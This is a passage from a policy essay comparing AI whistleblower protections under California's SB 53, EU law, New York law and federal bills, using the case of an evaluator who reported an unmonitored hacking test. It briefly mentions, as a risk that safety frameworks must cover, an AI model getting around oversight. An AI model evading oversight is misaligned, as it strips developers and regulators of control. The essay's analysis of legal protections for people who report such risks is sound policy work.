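The second ground is that the developer has broken SB 53's own transparency rules, which I think may prove more useful. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a reckless test that no statute mentions becomes illegal if the company promised in its framework not to run it. The framework must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about something close to this before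 the Hugging Face breach. If a company promised in its framework to monitor internal tests and didn't, any employee could report the violation to the state.

This closes part of the gap, but it also rewards companies for making vague commitments. Staff have something definite to report if a company breaks a promise to monitor every test, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" leaves them arguing about what "appropriate" means.

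Staff can also report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or a critical safety incident that the company failed to report to the state within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Where a report can go

The act protects a covered employee who reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or nonprofits. LawAI isn't sure that a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", because the act doesn't define the term.

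LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The two offices can pass a report on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, which may be the most they can do with a warning about a lawful test.

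Developers may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from making these reports. This rule wouldn't have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, criticise the company in public.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and its actions in response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but this rule doesn't entitle an officer or director to see a report that accuses them. The act requires more here than OpenAI's published policy, which doesn't commit the company to regular reports to the board. But the act doesn't specify who prepares the quarterly material, and at Wells Fargo, one presentation to directors left out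 most of the dismissals they had asked about.

LawAI finds other weaknesses in the channel:

- The process only has to be "reasonable", so a company could apparently let its own lawyers run it.
- Nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report. If only covered employees can use the channel, it has fewer people to suspect.
- An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and fired her.

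Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits the act with requiring a secure channel and making companies tell staff about their rights. A developer can tell them by posting a notice at work or by sending one each year that every covered employee acknowledges. If AIWI is right that many AI staff don't know about their company's reporting system, the notice may help more than its small part in the statute suggests.

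### Proving retaliation

If a covered employee reports a danger in March and the company fires her in April, citing poor work, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it needn't have been the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. Bad appraisals from the previous year would help the company much more than one her manager wrote after she made the report.

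A whistleblower who sues the company can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to get her job back. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether her treatment will deter colleagues from using their own rights. The order stays in force if the company appeals, but the company can still discipline her for something unrelated to her claim.

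LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking the act's transparency rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's revenue. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, since the employee can recover damages and lawyer's fees.

Neither LawAI's analysis nor the two papers on AI whistleblower law that AIWI published in July 2026 mention a lawsuit or penalty under SB 53's whistleblower chapter. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The individual employee reports are exempt from California's public records law.

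Those totals will be as hard to interpret as any hotline count, and the attorney general's total will leave out reports that staff made only through internal channels.

### Late amendments and the case for a narrow law

Lawmakers were still changing SB 53 shortly before it passed. A California Legislature analysis dates one set of Assembly amendments to 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the bill became law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

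Industry was divided over the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

According to LawAI, one argument for limiting the strongest protection to safety staff is that they can judge the risks best and so will send better reports. In an invented example, a company's covered employees send ten reports a year, of which six are well founded. Extending the law to everyone else brings in 40 more, of which eight are well founded. The attorney general then has 50 reports, and 28% of them are worth pursuing, down from 60%. If the office can investigate 20 and picks them at random, it will find between five and six real problems on average,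 slightly fewer than the six it would find under the narrow law. If it can sort the reports first, it could find up to 14.

The argument for a narrow law is therefore strongest when the office receiving reports lacks the expertise to sort them. California may lack that expertise now, since LawAI urges the state to give both agencies access to AI specialists. But hiring a few specialists seems better than leaving an engineer unprotected because of her job title.

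Narrow coverage also protects secrets. A description of a dangerous test may explain how to repeat it, and every additional person with a right to disclose it adds some risk of a leak. That risk is a good reason to control who receives reports, but a weaker reason to control who may send them, because the attorney general's office would handle the information either way.

The definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" may change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "covered employee".

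### Europe and New York

The European Union instead extended its existing Whistleblower Directive, which since August 2026 has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool before those protections began, so early users were less certain of being protected. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), two of whom advised on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

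The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and those who work for contractors and suppliers. A report must concern a breach of EU law, so the directive doesn't directly cover dangers that are lawful. However, "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically violating them. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a test that would be lawful in Texas might count as a breach in Europe.

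Most people at the leading American companies work in the United States, which limits how much the directive can protect them. A researcher in San Francisco may be able to warn the AI Office, but she probably couldn't use European law to get her job back.

New York also has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The state's general whistleblower law covers staff there regardless of what protections the RAISE Act offers, and it protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. LawAI notes that this whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers contractors as well as employees, and substantial dangers to public health or safety as well as illegal acts. A report that a company had broken the RAISE Act would also count as a report of a legal violation.

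In September 2026 New York's attorney general issued an alert asking AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices, and state law protects both kinds of report. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), workers can submit complaints anonymously through a secure portal. Any rise in reports may be brief, since the effect of OSHA's press releases on tips wore off within six months.

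### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025, and the House has a matching bill, H.R. 3460. The legislation would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law related to AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress, or someone at the company with the authority to deal with the problem.

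According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department didn't act. She could get her job back, with double back pay. She would normally have six years to bring a claim, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. Her employer couldn't hold her to an earlier agreement to arbitrate disputes.

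The bill has support from both parties, but Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, shows no progress since its introduction. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

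Senator Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists backers that range from the National Decency Coalition to the National Employment Law Project. AIWI also wants the bill to pass, preferably with the changes that Gitau and colleagues propose:

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful dangers | Covered if the company failed to "appropriately respond" | Remove that condition |
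| Violations | Federal law only | Add state laws on AI |
| People | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Add anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement |
| Penalties | None beyond what the whistleblower recovers | Fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and possible prison for individuals |
| Back pay | Double, with no mention of shares | Include shares explicitly |
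| Proof | The report contributed to the punishment | Presume retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days |
| Visas | No specific protection | A temporary right to stay and work |
| Going public | Not covered | Covered if other routes fail or the danger is imminent |

The condition about an appropriate response could weaken protection the most. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring got a reply that cited only the release schedule. A company in that position could argue that it had considered the warning and responded appropriately, and a court would have to judge the response before deciding whether the employees were protected. The condition may be meant to stop people from reporting dangers that the company is already fixing, but an employee often can't see what the company is doing about a danger, so she would risk losing protection if she guessed wrong.

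Whether back pay includes shares matters because AI companies pay so much of their staff's income in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court left equity out, double back pay for a year without work would be about $480,000 to $620,000. That is roughly a full year's income, so the doubling would make up for the missing equity. But someone who also forfeited $2 million in unvested shares would recover only about a quarter of what she lost.

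The 90-day presumption copies a Californian rule. Safety staff raise concerns so often that almost any dismissal of a safety employee would come within 90 days of their raising one, so the law would presume it was retaliation. The company could rebut the presumption, but it would start every such case at a disadvantage.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that a company may argue that a safety researcher who reports a risk is merely doing her job, and that such "duty speech" isn't whistleblowing. Not every state protects duty speech. If the argument succeeds, the people AI companies hire to find dangers would have less protection than employees who learn of them by chance. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 described their outside contacts as ordinary work, so a lawsuit over a similar dismissal could depend on whether duty speech is protected. I would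 protect it, even though this will sometimes be too generous.

In two papers published in July 2026, AIWI gives inconsistent advice on whether the law should protect whistleblowers who go public. Ganz and Koch call such protection unprecedented in the United States and don't recommend it. Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, also call it unprecedented but recommend it under certain conditions. "Unprecedented" is too strong, because federal employees already have some protection when they talk to the press. In 2015, the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights.

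### A federal draft that could displace state law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its contents page lists whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as transparency and independent verification. Sayidali and colleagues think those protections, in section 113, meet best practice only "to an extent", and they prefer Grassley's bill. Obernolte also supports Grassley's bill. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he called protecting people who report AI security flaws a matter of national security.

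The draft would also block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Californian staff could lose some or all of its protections while gaining the federal ones.

Whether that would be a good trade depends on more than the whistleblower section. Staff can report a company for breaking its own safety framework under SB 53 because the law makes the framework binding. If Congress removed that duty without replacing it with an equally strict federal one, breaking the framework would no longer be illegal, and staff would again need a law that protects them when they report dangers that are legal. A coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress in December 2025 to support Grassley's bill and oppose federal pre-emption.

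### The evaluator who told a safety group

The evaluator who warned a nonprofit about the unmonitored hacking test would probably lose under every law now in force.

| Law or bill | Covers her against the developer | Covers a lawful danger | Covers telling a private group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Yes, above the catastrophic threshold | No |
| EU directive | Probably, if she works in the EU | Only if the test undermines EU rules | Not usually |
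| New York's general law | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Federal bill as introduced | No | Yes, if the developer failed to respond appropriately | No |
| Federal bill with AIWI's changes | Yes | Yes | In some circumstances |

A law that protects only a developer's own staff and contractors doesn't cover an evaluator employed by an outside testing firm. Gitau and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in the federal bill, because outside evaluators may be the first to notice that a developer has published only its flattering results. They point out that Congress fixed a similar problem in Sarbanes-Oxley, extending it to subsidiaries after courts read it as covering only people employed directly by a listed company.

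Protecting the job of a whistleblower at an outside evaluation firm wouldn't be enough, because the AI developer can punish the firm instead. If the developer ends the partnership, the firm loses its access and perhaps its reputation, and other evaluators will notice. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the ban on retaliation to apply to any organisation that can influence the whistleblower's work through a written contract. They would also replace "individual" with "person", which can legally include the firm.

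Her decision to report to a private safety group is the hardest part to defend. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning rather than the channel. This argument has some force for AI, since a safety group may understand the test better than an attorney general's office does. But a private group can't order the developer to stop and may have no legal duty to keep the details secret. Lawmakers could address both problems by approving a few outside experts to receive such reports under strict confidentiality rules and pass the serious ones to a regulator.

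Under current laws, she would have done better to go to a government body. New York's portal would take her complaint anonymously, though if only four evaluators knew about the test, the developer could soon guess who had sent it. If she mainly wanted to know whether her worry was reasonable, she could have used AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets AI staff put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. She could have asked whether hacking tests normally run with an open internet connection, without saying whose test it was.
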